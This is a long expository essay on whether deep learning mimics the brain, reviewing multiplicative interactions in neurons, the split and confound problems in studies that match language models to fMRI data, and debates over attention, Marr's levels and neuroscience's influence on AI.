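In *Visual Representations Derived from Multiplicative Interactions*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2020) tested multiplication in vision more directly. They multiplied together nearby features that several kinds of convolutional network extract from an image, and used the products to predict people's fMRI responses to objects. The products predicted responses throughout the ventral stream, the series of visual areas that recognises objects, and were competitive with the best deep networks trained on labelled images. They also worked well when the filters that extracted the features were random or designed by hand, so training was unnecessary.

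They suggest that multiplication may be a standard operation in human vision. If it is, we would expect this result. But an encoding model can only add up its features, so any rich set of nonlinear combinations could improve its predictions, and products are just one such set. To show that products are special, one would have to compare them with an equal number of features combined in some other nonlinear way. Each voxel also pools the activity of many neurons, so the result doesn't require any single neuron to multiply.

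Recordings from individual neurons avoid the pooling problem. In *Quadratic computations maintain neural specificity to natural stimuli*, Rowekamp and Sharpee (2022) modelled neurons in visual areas V1, V2 and V4. Their predictions improved strongly when successive stages of the models included quadratic terms, which multiply pairs of inputs or square single ones. Rowekamp and Sharpee interpret these terms mainly as a summary of local recurrent activity, especially between features that suppress each other. On that reading, the product describes what a group of neurons does together, as in Salinas and Abbott's model of gain fields.

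### Neighbouring sentences in the test data

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) challenged the language results after reanalysing the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. The original analysis had divided the data at random, so a four-sentence passage might have its first, second and fourth sentences in the training data and its third in the test data. Brain recordings change slowly, so the response to the third sentence resembles the responses to its neighbours whatever the sentences mean. A model can therefore predict the recordings better by giving neighbouring sentences similar numbers.

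To measure the effect, they built a model that contains no language. It gives each passage its own set of numbers, which change gradually from one sentence to the next and are unrelated to those of any other passage. With random splits, this model predicted the fMRI responses to the passages better than GPT2-XL did. With contiguous splits, which keep each passage entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, it scores zero because it has no information about a new passage.

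The type of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL seemed most like the brain. The early and late layers scored highest with random splits, and the middle layers with contiguous ones. Across layers, the scores from the two types of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments with passages.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the reanalysis to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), an earlier version of which appeared in 2025 as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. With contiguous splits, models that use context still predicted brain activity better than static word embeddings did. But transformers that process text only forwards, such as GPT-2, no longer did consistently better than transformers that process it in both directions, or than the recurrent networks of the RWKV family. Among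 models that use context, the relationship between how well a model predicted words and how well it predicted brain activity also disappeared.

Another problem was how to combine a network's activity at many tokens into one set of numbers per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had used the activity at the last token, a full stop. That suits a network that reads only forwards, because its last token is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence. With this method, forward-reading transformers significantly beat bidirectional ones in 51% of comparisons on the passages. When Hadidi and colleagues instead averaged or summed the activity over all the tokens, forward-reading transformers significantly beat bidirectional ones in fewer than 10% of comparisons.

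### Length, position and untrained transformers

Contiguous splits do not rule out every simple explanation. For the passages, Feghhi and colleagues compared GPT2-XL with a few basic features. The table gives R², the share of variance in new responses that a model predicts. The rows add features step by step, except the one for GPT2-XL alone.

| Features in the encoding model | Experiment with 384 sentences | Experiment with 243 sentences |
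|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| Also static word embeddings | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| Also word senses and sentence structure | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| All of these together | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

In the smaller experiment, length, position and static word embeddings predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. In the larger one, their score was about 79% of GPT2-XL's. Most of what GPT2-XL predicts here does not require combining words in context, which is what attention does.

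The same analysis undermines the argument from untrained networks. Sentence length and position accounted for 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL could predict in one experiment and all of it in the other. Feghhi and colleagues also explained how an untrained network contains this information. GPT-2 adds a different list of numbers to the input at each position, and these numbers mark where a sentence falls in the passage. Its feed-forward units apply a nonlinear function that makes their average output positive, so the sum of their outputs over a sentence grows with the number of words.

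Neither effect depends on attention. In the larger experiment, the input layer, which comes before any attention head, scored best in six of ten random versions of the untrained network. The high scores of untrained transformers are therefore poor evidence that queries, keys and values resemble anything in the brain.

Position may be more than a confound, though. In the electrode recordings, activity rises from word to word within a sentence, and earlier research linked this rise to the construction of meaning. A feature that only counts words would predict this rise well without explaining it. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the brain responses that position predicts reflect position itself, linguistic content that varies with position, or both.

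### Replies and newer results

Samuel Nastase, who worked on the study of attention heads, reviewed the 2025 version in *Open reviews* (2025). He called the criticism of random splits "unequivocally correct" but warned against applying it to the whole field. The reanalysed recordings come from small groups, and the texts are unusual. Caucheteux and King used contiguous splits, as did Kumar and colleagues, so their results do not have this flaw.

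In the published version, Hadidi and colleagues make the same point and report that only one of 28 language studies that used other recordings had random splits. They add that larger studies with more natural stories often find that models which predict words better also match the brain better. Their own method may also put large networks at a disadvantage, because a network with many outputs is more likely to overfit with so little data.

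*LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for building encoding models, compared the two kinds of split on two fMRI datasets beyond the original three, and random splits inflated the scores on both. Position in the story could also affect scores in studies that split their data properly. Kumar and colleagues controlled for word rate and speech sounds but not directly for position, though they did filter out slow changes in the recordings, which should have removed part of any such effect.

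More recent studies support a match between language models and brain activity but make its cause less clear. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that the correlations persist with fewer features or other measures of similarity, and that they depend on training with human language. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the match improves with model size.

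*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) tested whether successive layers of a network best predict successive moments of the brain's response. Across eight models of one family, this correspondence became stronger with model size. It also became stronger when the network could use more of the preceding text. The smaller models have attention too, so attention alone cannot produce the correspondence.

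*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Transformers predicted activity across many brain areas in all three languages, and the result held across layers and architectures. But neither the predictability of words nor how much each layer compresses information explained which layers predicted brain activity best. The study concludes that the match between models and brains is more robust than researchers had thought, but "less informative about shared computational mechanisms".

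### Shared information and shared mechanism

A high score on new data, with simple explanations ruled out, shows that the network and the brain area share some information, and that weighted sums can extract it from the network. A network trained only on text therefore represents some of the same distinctions as a listener's brain.

Accurate prediction of brain activity is much less informative about how the model and the brain compute information than about what information they share. A circuit that multiplies and one that closely approximates the product by addition would get almost identical scores from an encoding model, and fMRI data with noise ceilings of 0.2 or 0.3 could not distinguish them.

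Networks with the same mechanism can also have different scores. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained one version of BERT to match brain activity poorly and another to keep its match. Both versions have the same attention heads and were similarly good at modelling language, but the first was significantly worse at predicting activity in the language areas of six participants.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose that language models may match the brain because learning to predict words leads them to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including the brain's. This is an alternative to the idea that they match because both predict upcoming words. The same argument applies to attention, which may match the brain because it is good at finding such features. If so, any other mechanism that found them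 would match the brain equally well.

Even ranking models by how well they fit can mislead. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out. It then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgments and fitted all 20 models to them. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the judgments. The study used behaviour rather than brain recordings, but encoding models use the same kind of flexible linear fit.

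### Comparisons that change only the architecture

The most direct way to test whether multiplication matters would be to compare networks that differ only in whether they multiply signals. Schrimpf and colleagues called for such controlled comparisons in 2021 but considered it too expensive to retrain many models. Few researchers have made them since, and none of the language studies above compares a network that multiplies signals with an additive one of the same size trained on the same text.

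Almost every model in these studies multiplies signals in some way. The two recurrent networks in the original comparison both had gates, and one was an LSTM. RWKV has gates and a form of linear attention. Only the static word embeddings have no multiplicative interactions, but they also ignore context, so we can't tell from their lower scores which difference matters. The reanalysis included GPT-2, which has ordinary feed-forward layers, and Llama 3.2, which uses SwiGLU, but these models also differ in their training text, size and many design details.

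Caucheteux and King came closer, because they trained all 36 of their transformers on the same text. The networks differed in depth, width and number of attention heads, and each had some effect on the score. But every network had attention, so the experiment could not show what would happen without it.

Researchers could train one transformer with SwiGLU layers and another with ReLU layers, as Shazeer did, or an LSTM and its subtractive version. They could then fit encoding models to both networks in the pair. They would have to compare the networks at points in training when both predict words equally well. Otherwise the network with multiplicative gates might score higher only because it had learned more about language.

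Any difference would probably be small. Adding the whole of GPT2-XL to the simpler features in the table raised R² by about 0.005 at most, and replacing one kind of layer is a much smaller change. Detecting its effect would take far more data per person than a few hundred sentences. Larger datasets exist, including the one in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, which has more than 90 stories for each listener.

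## What it can mean to say that deep learning mimics the brain

People who say that deep learning mimics the brain may mean that the brain inspired it, that its parts correspond to neural parts, that it computes similar functions by similar steps, or that networks and brains represent similar information, which is what encoding models test. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

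### Four claims about the resemblance

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system such as the brain. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) summarises them as the system's goals (the computational level), the processes that achieve those goals (the algorithmic level) and the physical mechanism (the implementation level).

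The fly's T4 cell and the locust's LGMD both approximately multiply two signals, so they match at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level: the T4 cell scales one signal by changing its resistance, while the LGMD seems to subtract logarithms and exponentiate the result. A computer program could follow the LGMD's steps exactly and still differ from it at the implementation level.

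| Claim | Marr's level | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The brain inspired deep learning | None, because the claim is about history | Designers used findings about the brain |
| The parts correspond | Implementation | Each unit, weight and product has a neural counterpart |
| Similar functions, computed by similar steps | Computational and algorithmic | Behaviour and intermediate operations both match |
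| Similar representations | Algorithmic, which covers representations as well as steps | Brain recordings resemble the network's activity |

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) made the claims about both inspiration and parts when it announced the Nobel Prize in Physics for John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton. In *They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, it wrote that the brain's structure originally inspired the technology, that nodes represent neurons, and that the connections "can be likened to synapses". This is a fair description of a Hopfield network, whose nodes add up weighted signals, but it leaves out that a transformer also multiplies signals together. The vision scientist Shimon Ullman made a more guarded claim about parts in 2019, describing deep networks as the result of "a highly reductionist approach to model cortical circuitry".

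Hinton has claimed that deep learning and the brain use similar steps. In a 2025 conference talk quoted by R&D World, he called large language models "the best model we have of how people understand language". He was discussing a small language model from 1985, designed as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and arguing against researchers who think people understand language quite differently. His claim is about how words get their meaning, so it does not require a neural counterpart for every attention head. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) more cautiously report excitement among researchers that deep networks "may offer theories of perception, cognition and action".

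Caucheteux and King claimed in 2022 that brains and language algorithms have similar representations, concluding from brain recordings that the two "partially converge". The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 209 Aran Nayebi* discusses Nayebi's proposal to make such similarity part of a Turing test for models of the brain. A model would have to resemble the brain internally as well as behave like it.

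Yann LeCun, who developed early convolutional networks, rejects the claim that deep learning works like the brain but accepts that some of its ideas came from neuroscience. In a 2015 interview quoted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said his least favourite description of deep learning was "It works just like the brain", and called deep learning "very, very far from what the brain actually does". In 2022 he co-wrote, with 26 others, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues), which calls neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI.

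### The argument from multiplication

Gates and attention suggest a simple argument that deep learning does not mimic the brain: modern networks depend on multiplying computed signals together, and these products have no direct interpretation in terms of neurons and synapses.

The blog post *A Neural Network* makes a similar argument, but its reason for thinking that attention fits the brain badly is that the number of hidden units depends on the length of the input. It recommends thinking of a deep learning model first as a chain of differentiable functions. The growing number of units and the products are separate obstacles, since linear attention removes the first and storing the keys in synapses removes most of the second.

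The argument is stronger for attention than for gates, because attention seems harder to replace. An additive network imitated even a small linear attention layer poorly, whereas Shazeer's transformers performed only slightly worse when ReLU replaced SwiGLU, and the LSTM without products performed only modestly worse than the original.

Attention most weakens the claim that a deep network's parts resemble the brain's. It does so only partly, because one can still read most of GPT-3's stored numbers as synaptic strengths. But a description in terms of neurons and synapses alone leaves out attention, the operation that sets a transformer apart from older networks.

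Nobody has shown that the brain lacks multiplicative interactions altogether, so deep networks and brains may still compute in similar steps. But there is less reason to think so now that artificial units no longer match neurons. If they did match, one might expect networks of these units to compute much as brains do. Without that match, separate evidence is needed that the steps are similar.

The argument hardly affects the claim about representations, because two systems can reach similar representations by different steps, and the evidence for the claim comes from recordings. Some of that evidence is weak, but for reasons unrelated to multiplication, such as badly divided test data.

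The claim about inspiration also holds, because a design can depart from whatever inspired it. LeCun (2016) made this point with early aircraft in *L'apprentissage Profond*, an inaugural lecture at the Collège de France. Clément Ader copied the bat, and one of his machines left the ground in 1890, 13 years before the Wright brothers flew. In his slides, LeCun says that engineers should draw inspiration from the brain but not copy it as Ader copied the bat.

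### Replies to the argument

The fly's T4 cell and gain changes in rat cortex show that neurons can multiply, so the products used in deep learning have some biological counterpart. But both examples are far more limited than an attention head's comparison of queries with keys. Several groups have designed neural circuits that could make this comparison, though nobody has observed a brain using one.

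Another reply is that networks of weighted-sum units were never faithful to the brain either. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, supports this with the history of convolutional networks. Their forerunner, Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. In the neocognitron, all the units of one type in a layer respond to the same pattern at different positions. But Hubel and Wiesel had reported in 1959 that different cells responded to regions of the visual field that varied in shape, and in size from 4° to 10°.

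The false assumption was very useful because units that respond to the same pattern can share their weights. A 5 × 5 filter applied at 10,000 positions needs 25 weights if all positions share them, but 250,000 if each has its own. Gershman concludes that the departure from biology was very important in practice.

This history is a problem for anyone who accepts convolutional networks as brain-like and rejects transformers only because they multiply. It does not help the claim about parts, since a critic can conclude that neither kind of network has the right parts. The two cases also differ. Cao and Yamins (2021) point out in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that visual neurons near the centre of gaze treat each part of space in roughly the same way. A shared weight in a convolutional network can therefore stand for many similar synapses. It is less clear what known neural operation the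 product of a query and a key in a transformer could stand for.

A stronger reply is that different parts can perform the same function. Additive units can together approximate a product, so a brain could use products even if none of its neurons multiplied. Weiskopf (2020) argues in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that cognitive models describe functional properties, which may not match how a system's mechanisms are organised. So a psychologist could propose that people remember by comparing a cue with stored keys, without saying which cells hold the keys.

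This protects the claim about similar steps only if the claim is specific enough to be wrong. Nearly any system with memory or attention selects relevant information, so the claim that the brain does too is too vague. The claim that the brain scores every stored item against a query and averages the items' values, weighted by the scores, would rule out most alternatives, but no experiment has confirmed it.

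A flexible mapping between network and brain can create the resemblance it is supposed to detect. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is the product of two signals that an additive network carries in separate units. No weighted sum of those units matches the neuron. If researchers allow the mapping to multiply the units, the match becomes perfect, but the multiplication happens in the mapping rather than in the network.

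### When a network explains a brain

Cao and Yamins try to specify how loose a mapping can be. They start from a rule David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011. Under this rule, a model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

Cao and Yamins add two requirements. First, the model must take new inputs of the kind the animal receives and produce the behaviour in question. Second, the mapping from model to animal must be of the same kind as the mapping between two animals of the same species. Neurons in the higher visual areas of two monkeys do not match one to one, so researchers often assume that the response of a neuron in one monkey is a weighted sum of the responses of neurons in the other, as in an encoding model.

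Researchers test a network by using its units, instead of a second monkey's neurons, to predict the responses of the first monkey's neurons. If the second monkey's neurons predict the first's with a correlation of 0.8, a network that also reaches 0.8 predicts them as well as anyone should expect.

These requirements rule out some models that behave correctly. A network with a single enormous hidden layer could approximate everything the visual system does, but matching it to a series of brain areas would take a very different kind of mapping from the one that matches one monkey's brain to another's. Cao and Yamins conclude that some deep networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of the ventral stream, at a suitable level of abstraction.

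They call the weighted-sum unit a "provisional abstraction" that researchers could replace with a more accurate one without giving up the framework. So if visual neurons turned out to multiply, modellers would need different units but could keep the same approach to explanation.

The framework is harder to apply when the network uses multiplication that the brain may lack. To test whether the products have counterparts in the brain, researchers would have to treat the queries, keys and scores as variables, as well as the output of each transformer block, and find neural activity that corresponds to each.

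The linear mapping may also be too loose. Some patches of visual cortex contain many neurons that respond to faces, and Cao and Yamins acknowledge that a weighted sum can change how common these neurons appear to be. In 2021, nobody had enough data to tell whether even two monkeys match under such a mapping.

Other researchers deny that deep networks explain vision at all. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different ideas of what counts as an explanation. Anyone who requires a detailed causal match can object, as Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues did in 2022, that deep networks and the visual system are built too differently. Bowers and colleagues also cite texture bias, the tendency of networks to recognise objects by surface texture, whereas people rely on shape.

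In a 2022 experiment, Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love fed recorded brain activity into a network in place of its own activity. Even activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when it entered at a high layer. This counts against the idea that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas.

Colaço, Craver and colleagues point out that researchers can use an operation in a model without claiming that the brain performs it. A model may detect edges by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of an image from a slightly blurred one, but it is "an extra step" to say that cells in the thalamus do the same. By this standard, the argument from multiplication is a good objection to the claim that the cortex computes the transformer's products, but not to the claim that the cortex shares only the network's layered organisation or the information it represents.

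### How much AI owes to neuroscience

Hassabis and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, argue that AI has long depended on neuroscience and should continue to. They think neuroscience can suggest new methods and support existing ones, since finding a method in the brain is evidence that it belongs in a generally intelligent system. They treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and care more about Marr's computational and algorithmic levels than about implementation.

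They count attention among the ideas that AI has taken from neuroscience. Their main examples are image networks that took a series of "glimpses", choosing where to look next much as the visual system shifts its attention. This reduced computation and helped the networks ignore clutter. They say neuroscience also inspired attention to the contents of memory, as in translation networks. For the LSTM, they claim only "close parallels" with earlier networks that neuroscience had inspired. These parallels are weak evidence that neuroscience influenced the LSTM, because its gates were designed to solve the vanishing gradient problem.

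Transformer attention seems to share a goal with biological attention more than a method, so the brain's influence is clearer at the computational level than at the algorithmic one. A network that takes glimpses processes one region and skips the rest, whereas a standard transformer processes every token. Zador and colleagues say that the brain only "loosely inspired" attention networks, and that AI often draws on neuroscience that is decades old. They see this as a missed opportunity and call for more researchers trained in both fields.

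They also criticise large language models for lacking recurrence, which the brain uses extensively. Recurrence has since returned in models such as Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3.5, but for engineering reasons. Irie and Gershman say this line of work aims to build models that process long sequences efficiently and still train in parallel.

Gershman argues that ideas have flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. The disagreement with Hassabis and colleagues is clearest over temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its predictions of reward instead of waiting for the final outcome. Hassabis and colleagues call its development "inextricably intertwined" with research on animal conditioning. They stress that a signal can become significant to an animal by being associated with another signal, not directly with food or pain.

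Gershman compares two works on conditioning by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who invented temporal difference learning. Their 1981 paper and 1990 chapter drew on largely the same animal experiments, but only the chapter used the method. If the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, Gershman argues, the method might have appeared in 1981. It came only after Sutton and Barto had worked out the structure of the engineering problem. This is good evidence that the animal data were not enough, but not that they were unnecessary, since an interest in animals may have led Sutton and Barto to the problem.

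Irie and Gershman go further, arguing that AI's development became more open-ended because it separated from the goals of neuroscience. The history of gates and attention mostly fits their view. Gated linear units spread because they worked, although there was no agreed explanation of why, and König and Negrello accept that biology plays at most a peripheral role in work on transformers. Hopfield's memory network came from research on the brain, and its modern form has the same equation as attention. But Ramsauer and colleagues published that equivalence in 2020, three years after the transformer appeared, so it does not show that attention descended from Hopfield's work.

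It is hard to settle how much AI owes to neuroscience because "inspiration" is so vague. Gershman accepts that engineers could never transfer every biological detail, but warns that the word means very little if any loose resemblance counts as inspiration.

### When neuroscientists borrow attention

Neuroscientists now use transformer attention as a hypothesis about how the cortex works. König and Negrello treat each cortical column as a token and assign the transformer's other components to connections within and between columns. Granier and Senn assign them differently in their circuit.

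| Component | Granier and Senn | König and Negrello |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Reaches upper-layer cells near the cell body | Arrives in layer 1 as feedback from other areas |
| Key | Reaches the apical dendrites of upper-layer cells, from thalamic fibres that end largely in layer 1 | Travels sideways between columns in layers 2, 3 and 5 |
| Value | Reaches the lower dendrites of layer 5 cells | Passes from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 |

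Layer 1 carries keys in one proposal and queries in the other. It receives fibres from the thalamus as well as feedback from other cortical areas, so the anatomy fits both assignments and favours neither. König and Negrello say that their mapping is not unique, literal or complete.

Irie and Gershman see "a convergence of natural and artificial intelligence" in the similarity between fast weights and synaptic plasticity. If engineers and evolution arrived at the same method independently, that suggests the method is good. Gershman recommends looking for such cases, though a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good. An apparent match could instead be projection, where researchers find attention in the brain because they have described the brain in terms of attention.

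Neuroscientists can borrow an idea from another field without merely projecting it onto the brain, as long as the evidence could have contradicted it. Gershman argues that they have no "innocent eye" and always need concepts to interpret their data. Information theory and Fourier analysis, for example, came from outside biology and became standard tools for studying the brain.

Gain modulation and divisive normalisation are good candidates for convergence, because physiologists had recorded both long before the transformer existed. There is no such independent evidence for queries, keys and values. König and Negrello note that this structure had not been a major focus of neuroscience, and they relax many of the transformer's features to make it fit the cortex. Their version has no exact equations and no separate table of attention weights. It replaces discrete tokens with features on a continuous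 map, and it replaces the single forward pass with constant feedback. The remaining idea is that context multiplies signals and so routes information. Neuroscientists had proposed versions of that idea before 2017, so finding it in the cortex would not be evidence for anything specific to transformers.

Modellers can also build a resemblance into a network without intending to. Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* summarises 2022 work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which very few networks developed units resembling grid cells unless the researchers made specific, biologically implausible choices. Rylan Schaeffer, who worked on the study, said that researchers needed to "bake in" the result. Such units are therefore weak evidence unless they appear under a wide range of design choices, although the study does not show that the grid-like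 units in Whittington and colleagues' transformer were built in.

A stricter test of the borrowed hypothesis would be to silence one input to layer 1 at a time while an animal selects among several objects. If thalamic fibres carry the keys, as Granier and Senn propose, silencing them should disrupt the comparison even when the feedback is intact. If feedback carries the query, as König and Negrello propose, silencing it should remove the influence of the animal's goal but leave the columns' keys and values in place. The experimenters would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that the silenced fibres merely excited the cells.
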